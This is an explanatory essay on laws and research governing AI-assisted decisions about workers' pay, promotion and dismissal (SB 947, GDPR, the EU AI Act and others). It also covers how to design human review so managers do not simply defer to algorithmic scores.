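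The unions that sponsored the bill argued that automated management is more powerful and more secretive than the pressure employers have always applied. They wrote that Amazon's speed quotas had led warehouse workers to skip bathroom breaks and safety measures. They wanted a human to check dismissals because software makes mistakes and employers can abuse it. They also cited ResumeBuilder's survey, but left out the word "often" when they wrote that a fifth of managers who use AI for such decisions let it make the final one. When Newsom signed the law, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) celebrated it as a step towards "human control over this technology". The unions had also argued that the bill would stop employers from disciplining people for things they were only predicted to do, but that argument no longer applies because the general ban on such predictions is gone.

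The Chamber's coalition replied that the bill would burden businesses of every size, regulate low-risk tools, and expose small employers to costly lawsuits over any misstep. It also feared that employers would give up tools that could reduce bias. That last concern has some merit because part-timers may fare better under a tested score than under a prejudiced manager. But the objections about lawsuits and low-risk tools are weaker now that workers can't sue directly and the main duties apply only to discipline and termination.

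Like the 2025 bill, the final law doesn't define "discipline", so employers still have to work out what counts. SHRM warned that the term in the bill could include verbal warnings, improvement plans, schedule changes and smaller bonuses. Tom's written warning for lateness is surely discipline, but it's much less clear whether cutting Irene's bonus for refusing overtime would be.

### Can anyone prove "primarily"?

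SB 947 doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* predicts that employers and workers will litigate its meaning. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* had already criticized the 2025 bill for drawing no clear line between relying solely and relying primarily on a system. The line between relying primarily on a system and merely consulting it matters more, because the duties start when reliance becomes primary.

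Suppose the insurer has 4,000 employees and its system flags 40 of them for possible dismissal. A director spends a week reading those 40 files and dismisses ten people. The insurer could accurately say that she relied mainly on the files, since she rejected 30 of the system's 40 suggestions. One of the ten could answer, just as accurately, that nobody opened the files of the 3,960 people the system didn't flag, and that he would still have a job if it hadn't flagged him.

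A court could ask whether the director would have dismissed him without the system. But she may not know, since people in experiments often misjudge how much advice has influenced them. This test might also cover too many decisions, because a score she barely considered could still change the outcome of a close case.

The law helps workers by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the required steps. Records may also help workers. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a lobby group whose members include Workday, points out that separate Californian discrimination rules already require employers to keep data from such systems for four years.

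But a worker first has to know that the employer used a system. Under SB 947, she learns this from a notice that the employer sends only if it accepts that it relied primarily on the software. An employer that understates the software's role can therefore skip both the review and the notice, and the worker may never learn that there was anything to challenge. The 2025 bill would have largely closed this gap by requiring employers to tell workers about a system before using it. Newsom may have been right that this meant too many notices about harmless tools, but dropping the requirement also removed a check on how employers describe their other tools.

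The penalty may not be enough to stop the insurer from skipping reviews. Suppose a review costs $150, and the insurer expects one skipped review in 20 to lead to a $500 fine. Each skipped review saves it $150 and costs it an average of $25 in fines. The real risk is greater, because prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. National Law Review adds that employees may try to bring claims under the Private Attorneys General Act, a California law that lets them enforce labour rules on behalf of colleagues.

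A careful employer might instead review every dismissal in which a score played any part. This would take fairly little work, since the reviewer can use the system's own data. The notice is harder to accept, because few employers will want to tell someone they have just dismissed that the decision relied mainly on software. The independent investigation in the June version would have protected Irene better if the insurer had admitted relying on the score, but it would also have given the insurer more reason to deny doing so.

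### Whether the human is able to judge

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act writes into law much of what the Amsterdam court had to work out, but leaves regulators, courts and perhaps ministers to define "meaningful". It also lets employers automate more decisions than EU law does, as long as they don't use sensitive data such as health records. Employers must tell the person about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and provide a human who can intervene.

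California's privacy agency has more specific rules. According to the Business Software Alliance, they treat a human as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules cover promotions and dismissals, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. If Helen meets all three conditions, the insurer has no extra duties under this part of the rules. If she doesn't, the insurer must tell Irene in advance how it will use the system, and generally let her opt out or appeal to a human who can reverse the result.

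The agency considered covering any software that was a "key factor" in a human decision, but decided against it despite warnings that employers would keep reviewers in name only. The Business Software Alliance cited this history to argue that SB 947 was unnecessary. It overlooked employees whose managers meet all three conditions and still give a bad score too much weight. But the privacy rules have one advantage over SB 947. They let the insurer avoid the extra duties by giving Helen real authority and the knowledge to use it, while SB 947 lets it avoid them by persuading others that the score didn't matter much.

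The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies even when a human makes the decision. It classes AI used in hiring, promoting, dismissing or evaluating workers as high-risk. Software that does only a narrow preparatory task can avoid this classification, but not if it profiles people, as a readiness score does. A points table that experts wrote by hand might fall outside the Act, because the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. An employer that took its weights from experts, as Kuncel and colleagues advise, could therefore avoid the Act's duties even if it always followed the table's result.

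Article 14 of the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

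These requirements are better than a signature, but they mostly concern what the overseer is able to do. Helen could attend a course on automation bias, have full authority to reject the score, and still follow it every time. The Act also doesn't require a human to make each decision. The insurer could meet its oversight duties by having a few trained specialists watch a system that promotes people automatically, though Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply.

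The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who work through apps such as Uber. Only a human may suspend or end a worker's account, or make a decision that does equivalent harm. The worker can ask for written reasons and a review, and the platform must correct a decision that infringed her rights. The directive also protects the people who oversee the software from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, including overriding it. Helen has no such protection if her appraisal records how often she disagrees with the system. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and workers' protection will depend on how each country writes and enforces its version.

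Employees of ordinary firms may get similar rights later. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for all workers, under which humans would always decide on hiring, dismissal and changes in pay. The Commission doesn't have to propose one, but it has consulted unions and employers about the subject as part of a planned Quality Jobs Act.

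### Irene's promotion under each law

| Law | Trigger | Decisions covered | The human's duty | Notice | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software decides alone | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | Intervene when the person asks | Yes, explaining the logic | Since May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | No meaningful human involvement | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | Intervene when the person asks | Yes | Since February 2026 |
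| California's privacy rules | Software replaces human judgement | Hiring, pay, assignment, promotion, demotion, suspension, dismissal | Hear an appeal, unless workers can opt out | Before use | Compliance from 1 January 2027 |
| SB 947 | Employer relies primarily on the output | Discipline and termination | Corroborate the decision | With the decision | From 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Employer uses high-risk AI | Hiring, promotion, dismissal, evaluation, some task allocation | Oversee the system, with competence and authority | Before use, and to those affected | From 2 December 2027 |
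| Platform Work Directive | Platform uses automated monitoring or decisions | Those affecting people who work through the platform | Decide on suspensions and terminations, and review others | Yes, with reasons for serious decisions | National law due by 2 December 2026 |

Suppose all these laws are in force and Irene works where each one applies. If the system promotes Tom without anyone checking the decision, she can rely on the GDPR, the British Act or California's privacy rules. Under the GDPR and the British Act, she would have to show that missing the post affected her significantly enough, which seems likely for a senior job with higher pay.

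If Helen clicks "approve" after 20 seconds, Irene still has a good case under those three laws, because Helen's part was arguably symbolic. But Irene would need evidence of what Helen did, and the insurer holds the logs. Under the AI Act, Irene could ask the insurer to explain the system's role.

If Helen studies the disputed claims, considers the score and proposes Tom anyway, only the AI Act still clearly applies. The Act would require the insurer to give Helen suitable training and authority, and Irene could still ask for an explanation. Nobody would have to check whether Helen gave the score too much weight.

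SB 947 doesn't help Irene in any of these versions, since missing a promotion is neither discipline nor termination. The Platform Work Directive doesn't help her either, because the insurer isn't a platform.

None of these laws requires the decision-maker to know the employee. A trained personnel officer with authority over promotions who really examined Irene's file could satisfy them all without ever having met her. An employer that wants Helen's knowledge of the team to affect the result has to arrange that itself.

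## How to share analysis without handing over the decision

Even when Helen has the final say, the insurer can largely determine her decision by how it presents the analysis. It chooses whether she sees a score or the evidence behind it, whether she thinks about the case before seeing the analysis, and how much effort it takes to disagree. Researchers have tested some of these choices, but seldom on managers deciding about their own staff.

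### What to show

The insurer can show Helen a list of factors, or a number that covers only part of her decision. For example, it can show her the market rate for someone with Irene's skills, which is hard for Helen to work out alone, and leave her to decide what Irene should earn. A recommended rise of 1% would cover the whole decision. If the insurer has good evidence that its formula beats its managers' judgment, it should instead use the managers' ratings in the formula, as Kuncel and colleagues suggest.

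Explanations, which many employers would add to the score, can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations, according to earlier research cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative design in AI conversations. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. "Tom scored higher because of his output" gives Helen nothing to check, but a link to the claims that Tom and Irene each closed lets her see within minutes who took the disputed ones.

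A score on its own also looks more precise than it is. Suppose the readiness scores are forecasts that typically miss by 8.4 points, like the forecasts of seniors' ratings discussed earlier. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, Tom's lead of 81 to 74 gives him about a 72% chance of doing better than Irene. Helen might treat a 72% chance very differently from a ranking that puts Tom first and Irene second.

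The wording of a warning matters too. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found in a medical experiment that stressing the AI's risk of error worked better than stressing its accuracy. The insurer should therefore write "wrong about one person in four" rather than "right about three in four".

It should also list what the data leave out. An online hiring game in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) reminds players that they know which role they are filling, information the algorithm lacks. Helen's version might include the note, "These figures don't account for the difficulty of claims." But a manager with a favourite can make whatever assumption suits her about the missing information, so the note works best if she can ask someone to look up the missing figure.

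### Who may see that someone might leave

Some predictions can harm a person just by reaching her manager. Hewlett-Packard faced this risk in 2011, when its analysts Gitali Halder and Anindya Dey built a model to predict which employees would quit. *Predictive Analytics* (2013), an INFORMS article by the consultant Eric Siegel that quotes Halder, describes their method. They combined two years of data on salaries, raises, ratings and job rotations with records of who had left, then used the patterns to give people a "Flight Risk" score.

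Hewlett-Packard sent the scores to only a few high-level managers, and Halder said that employees didn't know about the model. Siegel writes that the model scored all 330,000 employees. But Predictive Analytics World's *HP Piloted Program to Predict Which Workers Would Quit* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that calls the scheme a pilot, so it's unclear how widely the company used it.

The model's error rate is a good argument for keeping individual scores secret. The 40% of employees with the highest scores included 75% of those who later quit. In a workforce of 1,000 with 100 leavers, 400 people would have high scores but only 75 of them would leave, so a manager who treated all 400 as disloyal would be wrong about 325. SHRM warns that identifying the individuals at risk of leaving can lead to problems, and that managers don't always have the training to use such findings well. If Helen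 expects Irene to leave, she might stop training her, which would give Irene a reason to leave.

But restricting the scores also keeps them from the people best placed to help. A senior manager who sees that Irene may leave doesn't know about her parent, and Helen, who does, never sees the warning.

The insurer could avoid much of this by sharing patterns instead of individual scores. Halder and Dey found that in one team that handled pay for salespeople, employees with more promotions were more likely to quit unless they had received a larger pay rise. Any manager could act on that without knowing anyone's score. The insurer would have to draw its patterns from large groups, since a pattern among Helen's nine people could easily identify one of them.

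Hewlett-Packard credited the model with helping to cut turnover in that team of about 300 from 20% in some regions to 15%. That is at most 15 fewer departures a year, and the published accounts give no comparison with a similar team without scores. The $300 million often quoted with this result is the company's estimate of potential savings.

### Judging first, then looking

The most direct way to protect Helen's judgement is to have her write it down before she sees the analysis. She proposes someone and gives her main reasons, then sees the system's output and may revise her proposal.

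In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three methods meant to stop people accepting AI advice too quickly. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

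| What participants had | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| AI suggestion with a slowing device | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the slowing devices recovered a little under half of the accuracy people had lost by seeing its suggestion. This is encouraging for Helen because participants could see the photograph the AI had misread, much as she can see things that aren't in Irene's file. But the devices didn't improve results overall, apparently because people also rejected some good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient roughly 67% of the time with the devices, compared with 72% when they saw its suggestion at once.

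Deciding first was also not clearly better than waiting or clicking a button. Buçinca and colleagues tried one version that displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure, without any step to slow people down, and it didn't help much.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), many people who had first judged a case correctly changed their answer after seeing an AI's wrong assessment. The researchers asked 150 people in Spain to rate three defendants' probability of guilt as high, medium or low from witness testimony. The AI was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. For the third, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. Both groups then had to confirm or change their answer, with the first group now having seen the assessment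 too. After this step, 43% of the first group and 34% of the second were right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Few people in either group endorsed the mistake (about 17%), but 45% settled on "medium", although the testimony pointed clearly one way. Helen might likewise set a pay rise halfway between her own figure and the system's, even if the system had made an obvious error.

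Deciding first can also make people use good advice more. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two brain teasers that tempt most people into a quick wrong answer. People without help got 33% right, and those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%. Those invited to answer first and then consult it got 67% and used twice as many prompts. But ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first helps people reject bad advice.

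In the experiment closest to Helen's work, reported in *Changing the means of managerial work*, Langer, König and Busch (2020) had 122 people choose between applicants in a simulated hiring task. Some saw a ranking of the applicants before reading about them, some saw it afterwards, and some never saw one. Those who saw it afterwards were more satisfied with their decisions, but no group chose significantly better than the others. The task was probably too easy to reveal a difference, since nearly everyone picked a top applicant by the fourth round.

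Measures meant to slow down people's decisions can fail. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three such measures didn't reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

On this evidence, the insurer shouldn't expect Helen's final decisions to improve much just because she judges first, but it would gain a record of what she thought on her own. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), which reports an experiment on workers using AI, explains why this is useful. If someone sees a recommendation first and then agrees with it, nobody can tell whether it influenced her.

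### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

Employers often ask for a written reason only when a manager overrides the system, which makes it easier to agree than to disagree. The regional director has four and a half minutes for each dismissal, so a 15-minute note on one override uses up the time for three other cases.

The insurer could instead ask for a short note in every case. It would have to ask for something specific, or managers who agree will write "I agree with the analysis". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how doctors sometimes have to name an alternative before they accept a diagnosis. Helen could give the best argument for the person she didn't choose. The same paper warns that too much friction adds to people's mental load and can make them perform worse, so two or three sentences are probably enough.

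None of the experiments above compared asking for reasons only for overrides with asking for them for every decision, so the case for always asking rests on incentives. It also depends on what the employer wants. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that experts explain each change they make to a rule's score. That makes sense if the rule has proved better than the experts and the employer wants few changes, but much less sense if the employer has kept Helen in charge because she knows things the system doesn't.

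Written reasons can also expose private facts. Helen shouldn't have to record that Irene has a sick parent to justify a pay rise. She could write "personal circumstances, discussed with the employee" and give details to a reviewer only if Irene agrees.

### Letting managers adjust the output

Some employers let a manager change a recommendation only within limits, for example by up to one percentage point of pay. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested such limits in 2018 and found that people making forecasts for money were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its answers. They made better forecasts as a result, and cared little about how large a change they could make.

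So a narrow limit can overcome a manager's reluctance and still keep most of the algorithm's accuracy. But it restricts her just as much when the system is wrong as when she is. If the system recommends 1% for Irene because it counted her leave as idle time, Helen can raise this only to 2%. The insurer therefore needs a separate way to correct faulty data and recalculate the recommendation. Newman and colleagues' bonus study also suggested that employees may not find the process much fairer.

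### Time, training and the power to refuse

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases.

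Faas and colleagues also draw four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to spot a problem, control over her own actions (which fatigue can weaken), and the motivation to do the job well. The regional director with 40 files arguably fails all four. She needs more time for each file. The insurer could also train her on old cases with known faults, such as a score that counted leave, so she learns where to look.

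She also needs to be able to refuse without getting a director's signature or being marked down in her own appraisal. The insurer can check whether she looked at the evidence and whether her decisions turned out well, instead of counting how often she disagrees.

### IBM's pay recommendations

IBM's *The business case for AI in HR* describes a tool that recommends pay to managers after reviewing dozens of data points, including market pay and the cost of replacing someone. According to SHRM, the tool, called CogniPay, also considers performance and demand for the employee's skills. At the time of the report, IBM was introducing it for tens of thousands of first-line managers. They could override any recommendation but generally followed it. Employees could see the pay range for people with their skills and compare their own salary with it.

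Diane Gherson, then IBM's head of personnel, told Fortune that managers know their staff better than the algorithms do and "still have the last word". She also said IBM won over sceptical managers by showing them the data behind a recommendation (Fisher, 2019, *An Algorithm May Decide Your Next Pay Raise*).

IBM lets managers refuse its recommendations, but it also presses them to agree. Its alerts cover which staff are ready for promotion and which may leave, and IBM says the alerts recommend decisions "that HR would like to see implemented". Unlike Hewlett-Packard, IBM warns an employee's own manager that the employee may leave.

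Gherson offered one result as evidence that managers should listen. The data had shown that a 10% raise for a certain group would cut their risk of leaving by 90%, and managers who didn't follow the advice to give it had twice the attrition of those who did. This doesn't show that refusing the advice caused people to leave, because managers who refused may have had unhappier teams to begin with or less money to spend. Gherson also said that a manager might have good reasons for wanting someone to go, and in that case a departure isn't a failure.

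IBM's account comes from interviews with 20 of its own executives, and IBM sells some of the personnel software described. The account is a reliable guide to how IBM wanted the system to work, but weak evidence that pay decisions improved.

### One pay decision under two designs

Suppose Helen can give Tom and Irene pay rises that add up to 6%. Over 50 weeks, Tom closed 1,550 claims and Irene 1,200. Tom was away for two of those weeks and Irene for five. The insurer has the same records under both designs.

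| | Weak design | Strong design |
|---|---|---|
| Output | "Tom 5%, Irene 1%" and "Irene: high risk of leaving" | Claims per week worked, current pay and market range, with a note that claim difficulty is missing |
| Order | Recommendation first | Helen's proposal first |
| Reasons | A page and a director's signature if she disagrees | Two sentences either way |
| If she does nothing | Rises take effect on Friday | Nothing happens until she decides |
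| Record | Final rises | First and final proposals, reasons and evidence checked |

Under the weak design, Helen opens the page on Friday morning with seven other people to consider. She remembers the disputed claims but has no time to write a page about them. She also wonders why she should argue for someone who is about to leave. She approves both rises, and the insurer's records show that she agreed.

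Under the strong design, the manager first proposes 5% for Irene and 1% for Tom, because of the disputed claims and the two newcomers. She then opens the analysis, reads that it doesn't account for the difficulty of claims, and asks the claims office how many disputed claims each person handled. Irene handled 300 and Tom 50, and disputed claims typically take twice as long as others. If each disputed claim counts as two, Irene did the work of 1,500 ordinary claims in 45 weeks and Tom 1,600 in 48, which is 33.3 a week for both.

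Helen had assumed that Irene was well ahead. She also learns that Tom earns less than others in the same job. She still gives Irene credit for the newcomers, but she changes the rises to 3% each and writes down why. Nobody has shown her a prediction about whether Irene will leave. She knows that people across the company who go two years without a proper rise often leave, and she asks everyone on the team about their plans.

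The same steps could have worked against Irene. If only 40 of her claims had been disputed, her figure would have been 27.6 a week, and Helen would have had little reason to refuse Tom a larger rise. Even with the strong design, the insurer can't tell whether Helen's first proposal came from knowledge or favouritism, but the design does leave a record that someone can compare with her other proposals.

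### Checking the overrides

The insurer should log Helen's first proposal, the version of the analysis she saw, when she opened it, her final decision and her reasons. Someone outside her reporting line should read a sample of these records. If several managers mention disputed claims, the insurer can add claim difficulty to the system for everyone. For a dismissal, the same log could help show that a human had corroborated the output.

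To learn whether the managers or the system judged better, the insurer has to look at cases where they disagreed. Suppose managers overrode 20 promotion recommendations last year, and 13 of the people they promoted did well. If 15 of the 20 people the system recommended would have done well, the overrides left the insurer with two fewer good seniors. But the insurer can't observe that second number, because those people never got the job.

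Recruitment has the same gap. At Jobindex, a Danish job portal, candidates contacted by recruiters can say whether a job suits them, and Kaya and Bogers report that this feedback also trains the recommendation algorithm. Candidates the recruiters don't contact give no feedback, so neither the recruiters nor the algorithm can learn from them that they would have been a good choice.

The insurer can narrow the gap. Tom still works there, so he could cover for the senior during a holiday, and someone who doesn't know the scores could assess both his work and Irene's. When a manager thinks two people are about equally suitable, the insurer could draw lots to decide who gets a temporary post, then compare results over many such posts. It shouldn't draw lots for dismissals.

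It could also test the design itself. Zhao and Wei suggest comparing people who judge alone, people who see only an AI prediction, and people who see the prediction with a rationale linked to evidence. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) cautions that how an experiment is set up can bias the people making decisions and so change the result. For example, managers who know they are being compared may read every file carefully for a month and then stop.

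The insurer should be careful about feeding managers' decisions back into the system. IBM says its pay tool can learn from what managers decide. If managers accept 90% of its recommendations, nine out of ten new examples repeat the tool's own advice, including its mistakes. It would be better for the system to learn from later results and from the proposals managers wrote before they saw its output.

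### Time and indifference

The strong design takes longer than the weak one, and a manager may object that it is too slow. Suppose the weak design takes Helen two minutes per person and the strong one takes 18. The annual pay review for her team of nine would take 2 hours and 42 minutes instead of 18 minutes, which seems a reasonable amount of time to spend on nine people's pay. The regional director would need 12 hours instead of three for 40 dismissals, but an employer that can't spare 18 minutes for each dismissal can hardly claim that a manager made the decision.

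The full procedure would be excessive for scheduling next week's shifts. The insurer could let the software draft the rota, let managers change it freely, and check a sample afterwards. Simply showing people the software's ranking after they have read about the applicants, rather than before, may add little time. In the study by Langer and colleagues, people who saw the ranking afterwards took about 24 seconds longer in the first round and 14 seconds longer in the fifth, and both differences could have been due to chance.

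Some managers who have already made up their minds will ignore the analysis, particularly if they have a favourite. But participants in the brain-teaser experiment consulted the AI more after trying to answer on their own, and those in the Spanish experiment gave the AI's wrong assessment too much weight even after judging correctly themselves. The insurer could also use the log to see which managers never open the analysis or never change their minds.

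A manager is sometimes right to ignore the analysis, because the analysis may be poor. If her decisions against it keep turning out badly over enough cases, the insurer should narrow her discretion or give the decision to someone else. If they keep turning out well, the insurer should find out what she knows and whether other managers could use that knowledge.
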